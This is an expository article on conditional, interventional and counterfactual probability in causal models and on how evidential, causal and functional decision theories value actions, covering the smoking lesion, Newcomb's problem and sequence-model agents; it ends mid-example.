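# Conditional probability and causal counterfactuals in the design of agents

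## Conditional probability, intervention and counterfactual

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it expects to follow from each. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the option, then adds up the products. It picks the option with the largest sum. The arithmetic is simple, but the phrase "the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the option" needs interpretation.

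The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the difficulty with a student who decides not to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He mistakenly treats his chance of passing as fixed, when it depends on whether he studies. He needs the probability of passing *if* he studies, and that "if" can be read in more than one way.

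Conditional probability, intervention and counterfactuals can be illustrated by extending an example from *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of a textbook by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A householder knows that her neighbour's roof gets wet whenever her own does. She comes home and finds her roof wet, so the neighbour's roof is almost certainly wet too. On another day, when both roofs are dry, she turns a hose on her own, and the neighbour's roof stays dry. Later it rains, and she wonders what would have happened if she had kept her roof dry under a plastic sheet. The neighbour's roof would still have been wet, because the rain fell on both houses.

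When she finds the roof wet, she conditions on that observation, revising her probabilities to account for it. Hosing the roof is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Her thought about the plastic sheet is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in this case if one thing had been different, given what she observed. In his Turing Award lecture, Pearl (2021) similarly divides the questions one might put to a machine into "What is?", "What if?" and "Why?".

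The readings often give the same number, but they differ when the event is correlated with something it does not cause, and agents that use different readings then behave differently. Under evidential decision theory, an agent conditions on its own action, while under causal decision theory it treats the action as an intervention. The same choice between readings arises for events outside the agent, such as whether someone presses its shutdown button.

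### Conditioning

The conditional probability of Y = y given X = x is the share of the probability of X = x that also has Y = y:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y and X = x) / P(X = x)

The formula requires only a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of values the variables can take. It does not use the direction of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence about the bias, so it raises the probability of heads on the second toss, but the first toss has no causal effect on the second.

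The formula also divides by P(X = x), so it is undefined when that probability is zero. This matters little for roofs and coins, but much more when the event is an action the agent is certain it will not take.

### Causal models and the do-operator

An intervention requires a causal model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets it out, such a model has a set of variables, arrows of direct cause among them, and for each variable an equation or a probability table that fixes how it depends on its direct causes, its "parents". In equation form,

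X_i = f_i(parents of X_i, U_i)

where the background term U_i stands for everything that affects X_i and that the model leaves out. "Direct" is relative to the variables on the list: add an intermediate step to the model and a direct cause becomes an indirect one. A common cause is a variable that influences two others, and so correlates them even when neither affects the other.

In a simple causal model, C = 1 represents a fall in air pressure, A = 1 a low barometer reading, and Y = 1 a storm. C is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A matches C with probability 0.9. Y is 1 with probability 0.8 if C = 1 and 0.2 if C = 0. Arrows run from C to A and from C to Y, with none from A to Y. The barometer is therefore a good predictor of storms but does not affect them.

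If the background terms are independent of one another and no variable causes itself through a loop, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

P(v_1, …, v_n) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i)

where pa_i stands for the values of the parents of V_i. In the barometer model this is P(c, a, y) = P(c) P(a | c) P(y | c).

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines do(X = x) as surgery on the equations. Delete the equation for X, put the constant x in its place, and leave every other equation alone. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is then the ordinary probability of Y = y in the altered model. On the diagram, the surgery removes the arrows that point into X. In the product, it removes one factor, which gives the truncated product formula:

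P(v_1, …, v_n | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i), over every variable except X

for combinations of values in which X = x, and zero for all others. Under do(A = 0), someone jams the needle at "high", the factor P(a | c) drops out, and P(c) P(y | c) remains.

| C | Y | Joint probability with A = 0 | Given A = 0 | Under do(A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
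| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Total for Y = 1 | | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Dividing the joint probability of Y = 1 and A = 0 by P(A = 0) = 0.5 gives P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.26, whereas P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.5. A high reading is evidence that a storm is less likely, but jamming the needle to produce a high reading does not change the chance of a storm.

The gap has a single source, which is easiest to see in the adjustment formula. Writing T for the parents of X,

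P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_t P(Y = y | X = x, T = t) P(T = t)

The law of total probability gives an expression for conditioning that differs only in the weights, Σ_t P(Y = y | X = x, T = t) P(T = t | X = x). Conditioning on A = 0 gives falling pressure a weight of 0.1, because a high reading is evidence against it, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Intervening leaves the weight at its prior value of 0.5, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

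The do operator replaces one probability distribution with another. The vertical bar in P(Y = y | do(X = x)) can mislead, because it suggests that do(X = x) is an event to condition on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that do(X = x) is not an event in the original probability space, and that a subscript on P would be more accurate.

### Counterfactuals

Suppose the day is over, the barometer read low and the storm came (A = 1 and Y = 1). What is the probability that the storm would have come if the barometer had read high?

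Evaluating a counterfactual takes three steps. The first is to infer the background conditions from the observations by ordinary conditioning. The second is to replace the equation for the variable being changed with its supposed value. The third is to predict the outcome using the altered equations and the inferred background conditions.

These steps need equations with explicit background terms. Let A equal C unless a "misreading" term fires (probability 0.1), and let Y equal C unless a "freak weather" term fires (probability 0.2). Two backgrounds fit the observation. Either the pressure fell and neither term fired (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36), or the pressure did not fall and both fired (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01). After conditioning on the observation, their probabilities are 36/37 and 1/37. Setting A to 0 does not change Y, because A does not appear in the equation for Y, so the storm comes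 in both backgrounds and its probability is 1.

The counterfactual probability depends on how much the observer saw. Someone who knows that the barometer read low, but not whether there was a storm, gives falling pressure a probability of 0.9. The chance of a storm, had the barometer read high, is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. "The probability of a storm if the barometer reads high" can therefore be 0.26, 0.5, 0.74 or 1 in the same model.

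The procedure above rules out backtracking, the philosophers' term for reasoning from a supposed event back to its causes. Backtracking is a natural mistake. For example, one might reason that if the barometer had read high, the pressure would probably have been steady, and so the storm would probably not have come. Under the procedure, a local override produces the supposed reading (the philosopher David Lewis spoke of a minor "miracle"), and whatever the observer inferred about the pressure does not change.

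In an example from Pearl's 2014 keynote slides, the supposition does change the outcome. A student's score Y depends on a treatment X and on study time Z through Y = 0.7X + 0.4Z + ε, where ε is the student's background term. Joe has X = 0.5, Z = 1 and Y = 1.9, so his ε is 1.15. Had he doubled his study time, his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 1.15 = 2.30. For a student picked at random, do(Z = 2) predicts an average of 0.8, if X and ε average zero. The two answers differ because the counterfactual uses Joe's own X and the ε inferred from his actual score.

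Interventions and counterfactuals use the same surgery on a causal model, but at different points relative to the observation. With an intervention, the observation is made in the world after the surgery, whereas a counterfactual conditions on the observation first and then performs the surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who does not recover. If doctors treated her with a drug and then saw that she did not recover, the probability that she recovered, given the treatment and the evidence, is trivially zero. If they know only that she did not recover, and ask whether she would have recovered had she taken the drug, the answer is no longer trivial, because her failure to recover makes it less likely that she took the drug and more likely that her immune system is weak.

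Counterfactuals also require a more detailed model than interventions do. A probability table for each variable is enough to compute the effect of any intervention, but two sets of equations can have the same tables and still give different answers about what would have happened. For example, if the pressure fell one day and a storm came, we can ask whether the storm would have come had the pressure held. Under the "freak weather" equation it certainly would not have, since the freak-weather term cannot have been active that day. Another equation gives each day a random storminess level between 0 and 1, and a storm breaks if the level is below 0.8 when the pressure falls or below 0.2 when it holds. The storm then shows only that the level was below 0.8, so there is a 0.25 chance that it was also below 0.2 and the storm would have come anyway. No observation of C, A and Y, or experiment on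 them, could distinguish the two equations.

The encyclopedia gives the example of a lawsuit brought by Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and has lung cancer. People like Ted have an 11% chance of lung cancer with asbestos exposure and a 6% chance without it. To win under American civil law, Ted must show that the probability he would have avoided cancer without the exposure is greater than one half, but that probability could be anywhere between 0.45 and 1. This problem does not arise for the barometer reading because A has no arrow into Y, so every admissible equation for Y gives the answer 1.

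### When the readings agree

Conditioning on X and intervening on X give the same probability for Y when no open path between them has an arrow into X. Pearl calls a path with an arrow into X a back-door path. Typically, it runs through a common cause, as in X ← C → Y, but it can also be an arrow from Y to X. For example, fire causes smoke, so smoke is strong evidence of fire, but filling a room with smoke from a machine does not start a fire.

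Whether a path is open depends on what the agent knows, so extra information can remove a spurious correlation or create one. Knowledge of a variable blocks a path that passes through it as a chain (→ C →) or a fork (← C →). For an agent that can see the pressure directly, conditioning therefore gives the same answer as intervening. Once it knows that C = 1, the chance of a storm is 0.8 whether it reads the barometer or jams it. Where two arrows collide (→ W ←), the path is closed until the agent learns about W or one of its effects. For example, two fair coins are independent, but after a truthful report that at least one came up tails, heads on one means tails on the other.

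The back-door criterion combines these rules. A set of variables S satisfies it if S contains no effect of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Observing X = x and setting X = x then give the same probability for Y among cases with the same values of S, and the adjustment formula gives the overall effect with S in place of T. S need not contain the parents of X. In a garden example from Pearl (2019), *Probabilistic Reasoning*, the season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, and either can make the pavement slippery. Someone who wants to estimate the sprinkler's effect on the pavement but has no record of the season can adjust for rain instead, because rain is on the same back-door path.

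When S is empty, the criterion covers the cases in which the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal. In a randomised experiment, a coin flip decides who gets the drug and nothing that affects recovery also affects the coin, so the difference between the groups is the drug's effect, give or take sampling error. Conditioning is also enough in chains such as Z → X → Y, where Z affects Y only through X. If the student's reasons for studying have no other connection with his result, the conditional probability of passing given that he studies is also the interventional one.

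A counterfactual probability equals the interventional one when there are no observations to condition on. When observations give information about background terms that affect Y, the two usually differ, as they did for Joe's score.

### What the do-operator requires

All of this assumes that the arrows are right, and data alone, however plentiful, generally can't determine them. Pearl illustrates this with two diagrams, one with an arrow from fire to smoke and the other with an arrow from smoke to fire. Both can represent the same joint distribution, and Bayes's rule converts the probabilities in one into those in the other.

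The barometer model has the same problem. In the data, A and Y are correlated, but the correlation disappears among days with the same value of C. Three diagrams produce that pattern: the common cause A ← C → Y, the chain A → C → Y, and the chain Y → C → A. Each can reproduce the entire joint distribution. P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) is 0.5 under the common cause and the chain from Y, but 0.26 under the chain from A, because moving the needle would then change the pressure, which would change the weather. An agent that had only observed, for however many years, could not tell from the data which figure was right.

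If nobody recorded C, and we allow for both a hidden common cause and some effect of A on Y, the data only narrow the interventional probability to between 0.13 and 0.63. On the half of days when the barometer reads high anyway, setting it high changes nothing, and those days contribute 0.13 to the probability of a storm. The data don't show what would have happened on the other days if the barometer had been set high, so those days could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5.

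Pearl concludes from cases like these that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. He compares such assumptions with Bayesian prior probabilities. The influence of a prior tends to fade as the sample grows, but the error from a wrong causal assumption does not. The principle is not specific to Pearl's notation, since Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, also hold that reasoning about interventions requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

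The assumptions can be modest, though. If causes precede their effects, the model omits no common cause, every combination of values has positive probability, and the diagram has no unnecessary arrows, then the distribution and the time order together determine the diagram. For the barometer, it would be enough to know that the pressure changes first, then the needle, then the weather. For continuous variables, it can also help to make assumptions about the form of the equations, for instance that they are linear and their background terms do not follow a bell curve. For variables with a few discrete values and equations of unrestricted form, as here, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the data can only narrow the possibilities to a set of equivalent diagrams.

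Even with a correct diagram, the surgery works only if one can replace a single mechanism without changing the others. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* includes this in its definition of a causal network, which requires the probability of a variable given its parents to be the same whether one observes the parents' values or sets them. Many real actions do not fully replace a mechanism. Regular cash payments to people on parole, for example, raise their incomes, but savings, work and family still influence those incomes, so the payments do not amount to do(income = x) for any x.

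A clean intervention, where possible, can also identify the missing causal arrows. Jamming the needle at "high" on a few hundred randomly chosen days and counting the storms would show whether the figure is nearer 0.26 or 0.5.

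## How an agent values an action

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in the probability by which they weigh each outcome. With U(a, y) for the utility of taking action a and ending up with outcome y, the two theories rank actions by

EU_e(a) = Σ_y P(Y = y | A = a) U(a, y)

EU_c(a) = Σ_y P(Y = y | do(A = a)) U(a, y)

Under either theory, an agent that has already observed something relevant conditions on that observation. The disagreement is only about the action.

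The standard test case, which philosophers call the smoking lesion, is the barometer model from the previous section with its variables renamed. C = 1 now means that a person was born with a lesion, A = 1 that they smoke, and Y = 1 that they have an illness. In this fictional world, the lesion causes both the illness and a taste for smoking, and smoking is harmless. Tobacco companies promoted a similar story about real cigarettes, with a gene in place of the lesion. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking.

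The probabilities are the same as before. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to the agent and the illness costs 100.

| | P(illness), conditioning | EU_e | P(illness), intervening | EU_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.74 | −64 | 0.50 | −40 |
| Abstain | 0.26 | −26 | 0.50 | −50 |

An EDT agent compares −64 with −26 and abstains. A CDT agent compares −40 with −50 and smokes.

CDT can be formulated without the do-operator, as David Lewis did in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes his version as Σ_K P(K) U(K and a), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. In the lesion model, only two hypotheses matter, that the agent will fall ill whatever it does and that it will stay well whatever it does. Each has probability 0.5, so smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40. EDT would replace P(K)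 with P(K | a), which for a smoker would raise the probability of the illness hypothesis to 0.74.

Most philosophers regard the versions of CDT as equivalent. Listwa (2018) disagrees in *The faulty signal problem*, arguing that Lewis's version still has agents revise their beliefs by conditioning, and so shares EDT's picture of the agent as someone who produces evidence.

The CDT agent values smoking at −40, but deciding to smoke tells it something about itself, and it should then expect −64, the average for smokers in this world. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, a primer by advocates of a rival to both theories, counts this as a technical defect of CDT, because the decision is right but the value assigned to it is wrong. The defect doesn't affect the choice here. An agent that has just decided to smoke should value abstaining at −74, since its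 chance of illness would have been 0.74 either way, so smoking is still better by 10.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a starker case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left it empty if it expected two-boxing. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

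An EDT agent whose utility is proportional to money calculates

EU_e(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU_e(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and takes one box. For a CDT agent, the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If q is its probability that the million is there, then

EU_c(one box) = 1,000,000q

EU_c(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

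and taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The structure is the same as in the lesion case, with the agent's disposition as the common cause of the prediction and the choice. Nor does the conflict depend on an uncanny predictor. With these stakes, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Since the agent wants only money, joining the poorer group seems irrational. Causal decision theorists reply that the one-boxers were offered better options. A one-boxer who found the million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. The textbook compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers but didn't become rich by buying the ticket.

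In the textbook's argument for two-boxing, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. The agent knows this before she speaks, so it already knows what a fully informed adviser would tell it to do. This seems to me the hardest argument for an evidentialist to answer, just as the record of winnings is the hardest for a causalist.

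Causal decision theorists can also accept part of the case for one-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two sides. A rational person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition prompts a favourable prediction, but once the person is in front of the boxes, the rational act is still to two-box. On this view, the two sides disagree partly about whether to evaluate acts or dispositions.

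### Managing the news and the tickle defence

Lewis criticized the evidential theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent manages the news when it acts to get evidence of a good outcome without making that outcome more likely. In the lesion case, an agent that abstains gives up a pleasure worth 10 without lowering its chance of illness.

News management can lead an EDT agent to pay to avoid information. In an exercise in the textbook, someone threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem unless the agent pays £100,000. An EDT agent pays because it would take both boxes if it saw the contents, and an agent that is going to take both boxes has probably been given an empty opaque box. The encyclopedia cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

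Arbital describes a case, however, in which a causal agent also pays to stay ignorant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor will fill the box only after seeing the choice. A CDT agent that doesn't know the order takes one box, because this adds 0.1 × $1,000,000 to its expected winnings, and a predictor that moves first will foresee this and fill the box. If the agent learned that the predictor was moving first, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee that and leave the box empty. The agent would therefore pay thousands of dollars, before the predictor acts, not to find out.

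Some causal decision theorists think an agent should consider some of the news its acts bring. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) holds that an agent choosing an act should ignore news that the world is good in ways the agent can't control, but not news that the act is in a position to improve the world.

The best-known evidentialist reply is the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. Eells (1982) defended the traditional theory against Lewis and another causal theorist, Brian Skyrms. He argued that a realistic agent knows more about itself than the lesion story allows. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, the agent can notice the urge before it decides.

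The lesion model can include this without changing its figures. Let T = 1 represent the urge, and suppose that everyone with the lesion feels it, nobody else does, and people act in line with their urges nine times out of ten. An agent that feels the urge then has a 0.8 chance of illness whether or not it smokes, so EDT assigns −70 to smoking and −80 to abstaining. An agent without the urge has a 0.2 chance of illness either way, so the values are −10 and −20. The EDT agent now smokes in both cases, as the CDT agent does.

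The urge need not reveal the lesion perfectly. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument, in which T is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells held that a common cause can influence a decision only through these, so that once T is known, the cause makes no further difference to the act:

P(A | T, C) = P(A | T)

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so given T, the act provides no further evidence about the cause, and P(C | A, T) = P(C | T). If the act has no effect of its own on the illness, then P(Y | A, T) = P(Y | T). On a causal diagram, T is on the back-door path A ← T ← C → Y, and knowing T blocks the path.

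The defence therefore works in the smoking case if the agent can observe whatever carries the lesion's influence to its choice. The same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and it is less clear that evidentialists should welcome that result, since many of them think one-boxing is correct and regard it as the main attraction of their theory.

Critics have also asked how an agent would come to know its beliefs and desires so completely. Khan reports that Huttegger thought earlier versions left this unexplained and borrowed a model of deliberation from Skyrms. In this model, the agent starts with some probability of choosing each act, treats its current leaning as evidence about the world, recalculates the expected utilities, and shifts towards whichever act now looks better. In Newcomb's problem, this process leads an evidentialist to take both boxes.

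Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus. Death has predicted which city a traveller will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1. If the prediction is 99% reliable, a simple EDT agent values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so it stays. A CDT agent struggles to settle, because the more it leans towards one city, the more attractive the other becomes. A more sophisticated causal agent may end up fleeing with a probability slightly below one half. Khan finds that Huttegger's method does not reliably make EDT and CDT agree here, because the outcome depends on exactly how the tickle operates during deliberation, which makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

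Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case that they say Eells's defence cannot handle. An artificial agent has invested in a company and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse, she sends it a message that asks for $100 million and explains all this.

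An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. But paying cannot prevent a scandal, and a policy of paying loses far more on average than a policy of refusing. An agent disposed to pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent disposed to refuse gets the message only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. The message is a common effect of the scandal and the prediction, so the two are correlated given that the agent receives it. This correlation does not require a lesion-like cause acting through the agent's desires.

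Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that conditioning on common causes is not enough even in cases without a predictor. He describes the tickle defence as EDT's way of imitating CDT by holding fixed whatever confounds the act and the outcome, but his example has no confounder. A machine runs well when a setting X matches a hidden state H. Each value of H is about equally likely, and the machine's own workings usually keep X matched to it. Suppose, for illustration, that they match 90% of the time. If someone forces X to a fixed value, this connection breaks and the machine runs well only half the time, whereas it still runs well 90% of the time if they go to the cinema instead.

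It seems that leaving this machine alone doesn't change its chance of running well, and that interfering lowers that chance. CDT accommodates both claims because leaving the machine alone is the absence of an intervention. With a single conditional distribution, though, the overall probability that the machine runs well is an average over the agent's possible acts. If the agent has a 0.2 chance of interfering, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so leaving the machine alone to go to the cinema raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9. The two claims can't both hold in this case unless the agent is certain not to interfere.

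An evidentialist can accept that going to the cinema is good news about the machine. The EDT agent still compares 0.9 with 0.5 and leaves the machine alone, so the example doesn't show it choosing badly. Vassend objects to the reasoning. Someone whose computer freezes about every three weeks would naturally put the chance of a trouble-free week at about two thirds, but under EDT that figure must account for the chance that they will try to repair it themselves. He adds that people often lack the numbers for an expected-utility calculation and have to argue directly from the two claims. He grants that EDT could succeed by keeping two distributions, one for the machine by itself and one that includes the agent, but sees no evidentialist reason to do so. If evidentialists may adopt any conditional probabilities they like, they can copy the interventional ones, and the two theories no longer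 differ.

EDT has the advantage of needing less information. As MacDermott and colleagues note, an EDT agent can estimate its probabilities by watching similar agents face the same decision. A CDT agent needs either causal assumptions or the results of an experiment that assigns acts at random, from outside, in a way no predictor could have foreseen.

### Act, policy or program

So far the intervention has set the agent's physical act. MacDermott and colleagues show what changes when it sets the agent's decision rule instead. They use "mechanised" causal graphs, in which every variable has an extra parent representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its other causes. For the act A, this parent is the decision rule R. It specifies what the agent does for each possible observation, so it amounts to a policy.

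In Newcomb's problem, the rule R influences both the act A and the prediction. Conditioning on A gives information about R, and through R about the prediction, so an EDT agent takes one box. The intervention do(A = a) cuts the arrow from R to A, so the act no longer carries information about the prediction, and a CDT agent takes both boxes. The intervention do(R = r) keeps both arrows out of R. An agent that evaluates rules this way takes one box for a causal reason, since changing the rule changes the prediction.

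It also matters whether the agent conditions on what it has seen. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Once it sees the million, an agent following either EDT or CDT takes both boxes. Such an agent will usually find the second box empty, and with a 99% accurate predictor its expected winnings are $11,000. If it could bind itself in advance to take only the second box when that box is full, its expected winnings would be $990,010. To get the same result without binding itself, the agent has to evaluate rules for acting without conditioning on its observation, and follow the best one. Theories that do this are called "updateless", and those that condition on the observation are called "updateful".

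Setting an agent's decision rule R can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose an agent plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If setting R means changing what this particular machine computes, the copy is unaffected. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. If setting R means changing what the shared program outputs wherever it runs, the copy's choice changes too, and the agent cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call the first interpretation physical causation and the second logical causation.

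Logical causation is the basis of timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT). Timeless decision theory uses a causal model in which some nodes represent logical facts, including the output of the agent's algorithm, and applies the do-operator to that node. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tell the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output of that function would have the best results. MacDermott and colleagues interpret FDT as an updateless theory that intervenes on the decision rule in a logical-causal model. They classify it alongside five alternatives, with these results:

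| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The case for FDT is that its agents do well on all of these problems. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it achieves more utility than CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT in the smoking lesion, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. There, a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. A CDT or EDT agent would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver, who can see this, leaves the agent behind. An FDT agent would pay, so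 it gets the lift. Arbital uses the example to answer the charge that such problems merely reward irrationality, since a selfish driver has an ordinary reason to refuse passengers who won't pay. A causal decision theorist can still reply that paying achieves nothing for a passenger who has already arrived.

Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent able to rewrite its own program would fix the problem only in part. If the agent knows that someone is about to copy it and that it will then play against the copy, it rewrites itself to cooperate, because both players will inherit the change. If the copying has already happened, it sees no benefit in the same change, because the change would have no causal effect on the copy.

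In one proposed blackmail case, a researcher has the agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent can commit to refusing. An agent that follows causal decision theory doesn't commit, because it treats the behaviour of the program she is studying as independent of its own choice. She can therefore predict that it will pay. A decision theory that accounts for the logical link between the agent's choice and the program's behaviour recommends committing, because the program would then commit too.

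An FDT agent needs to know what depends logically on what. An experimenter can measure the effects that CDT relies on by assigning acts at random, and those that updateless CDT relies on by assigning decision rules at random. MacDermott and colleagues know of no corresponding experiment for logical interventions, and conclude that we can't say even in principle how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. Arbital also acknowledges that the theory is formally incomplete. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It needs only conditional probabilities, and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers suspect are ill-defined.

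### Actions of probability zero

All of these theories require the agent to consider actions it will not take. A deterministic program that knows its own code and circumstances well enough assigns probability one to the action it will take and zero to the others. EDT's formula is then undefined for the others, so the agent has nothing to compare its actual choice with.

One remedy is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, but whether this works depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. Suppose the poor action is worth 1 and the best action 3, but damage from cosmic rays subtracts 5. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has certainly been hit, so the expected utility is 3 − 5 = −2. The poor action looks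 better, so the agent takes it, which confirms its low estimate of the best action. Making the cosmic rays rarer doesn't help, because they are still certain conditional on the best action.

CDT handles this case well. Intervening on A does not require dividing by P(A = a), and it leaves the probability of cosmic rays at its tiny prior value, so the best action is worth almost exactly 3. But the agent needs a model of what would follow from an action it never takes, and it must get that model from something other than its own record.

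But to cut the arrows into an action, the agent needs a causal diagram in which the action is a single node. A sufficiently detailed description of the world has no such node, only many transistors obeying the laws of physics. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a computer that might overheat when selecting an action takes a lot of computation. A diagram that treats the action as a single node may leave out the information needed to predict the overheating.

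Even with a suitable node, cutting the arrows into it specifies what happens downstream if this machine acts differently, but not what the program would have output. In the game against an exact copy, do(A = defect) describes a situation in which one machine defects while the other, running the same program on the same input, may cooperate, which is impossible if the program is deterministic. Intervening on the program's output instead avoids this mismatch, but the agent then has to work out what else in the world would change with that output. This is easiest when the opponent is an exact copy. The opponent might instead run the same algorithm in another programming language, imitate the agent only 80% of the time, or act on a rough model of what the agent will do.

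One proposal uses mathematical proof instead of the diagram. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a policy for which it can prove "if the program outputs this policy, this outcome follows". In the blackmail case, it proves that refusing leads to no blackmail, so it refuses. The approach fails for a program that can only output "Low". Once the procedure proves that the program does not output "Medium", it can also prove that outputting "Medium" would lead to the best possible outcome, because a false statement implies anything. It may then recommend "Medium" even when "High" is better.

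The procedure avoids this error when it evaluates itself. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, so it can never find such a proof as long as its axioms are consistent. It has other weaknesses, though. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and a program each write a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the total is at most 10. The person knows that the program can predict her and writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, so its greater predictive power leaves it worse off.

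The proof method also needs certainty about outcomes, which is rarely available. To maximise expected utility in an uncertain world, an agent could condition on the logical fact that its program outputs a given policy. If the program in fact outputs something else, the agent is again conditioning on an event of probability zero.

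## Agents that learn to predict their own actions

The theories so far take the agent's probabilities as given, but many artificial agents learn them from records. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, and a language model is a sequence model for text. If the sequences record a person acting, such as a driver's steering along with the view of the road, the model learns a single probability distribution over both actions and observations. A developer can turn the model into an agent by letting it act. The model samples an action from its prediction of what the driver would do next, adds the action to the record, receives the next observation, and predicts again.

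The model's input now includes its own past actions. If it simply conditions on this record, it treats each of those actions as the driver's, and so as evidence of what the driver knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting errors self-delusions.

### A guess that becomes evidence

Their minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows Θ opens that box, so the expert's action A always equals Θ. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew Θ beforehand.

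The model predicts the expert perfectly well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it can infer where the prize is:

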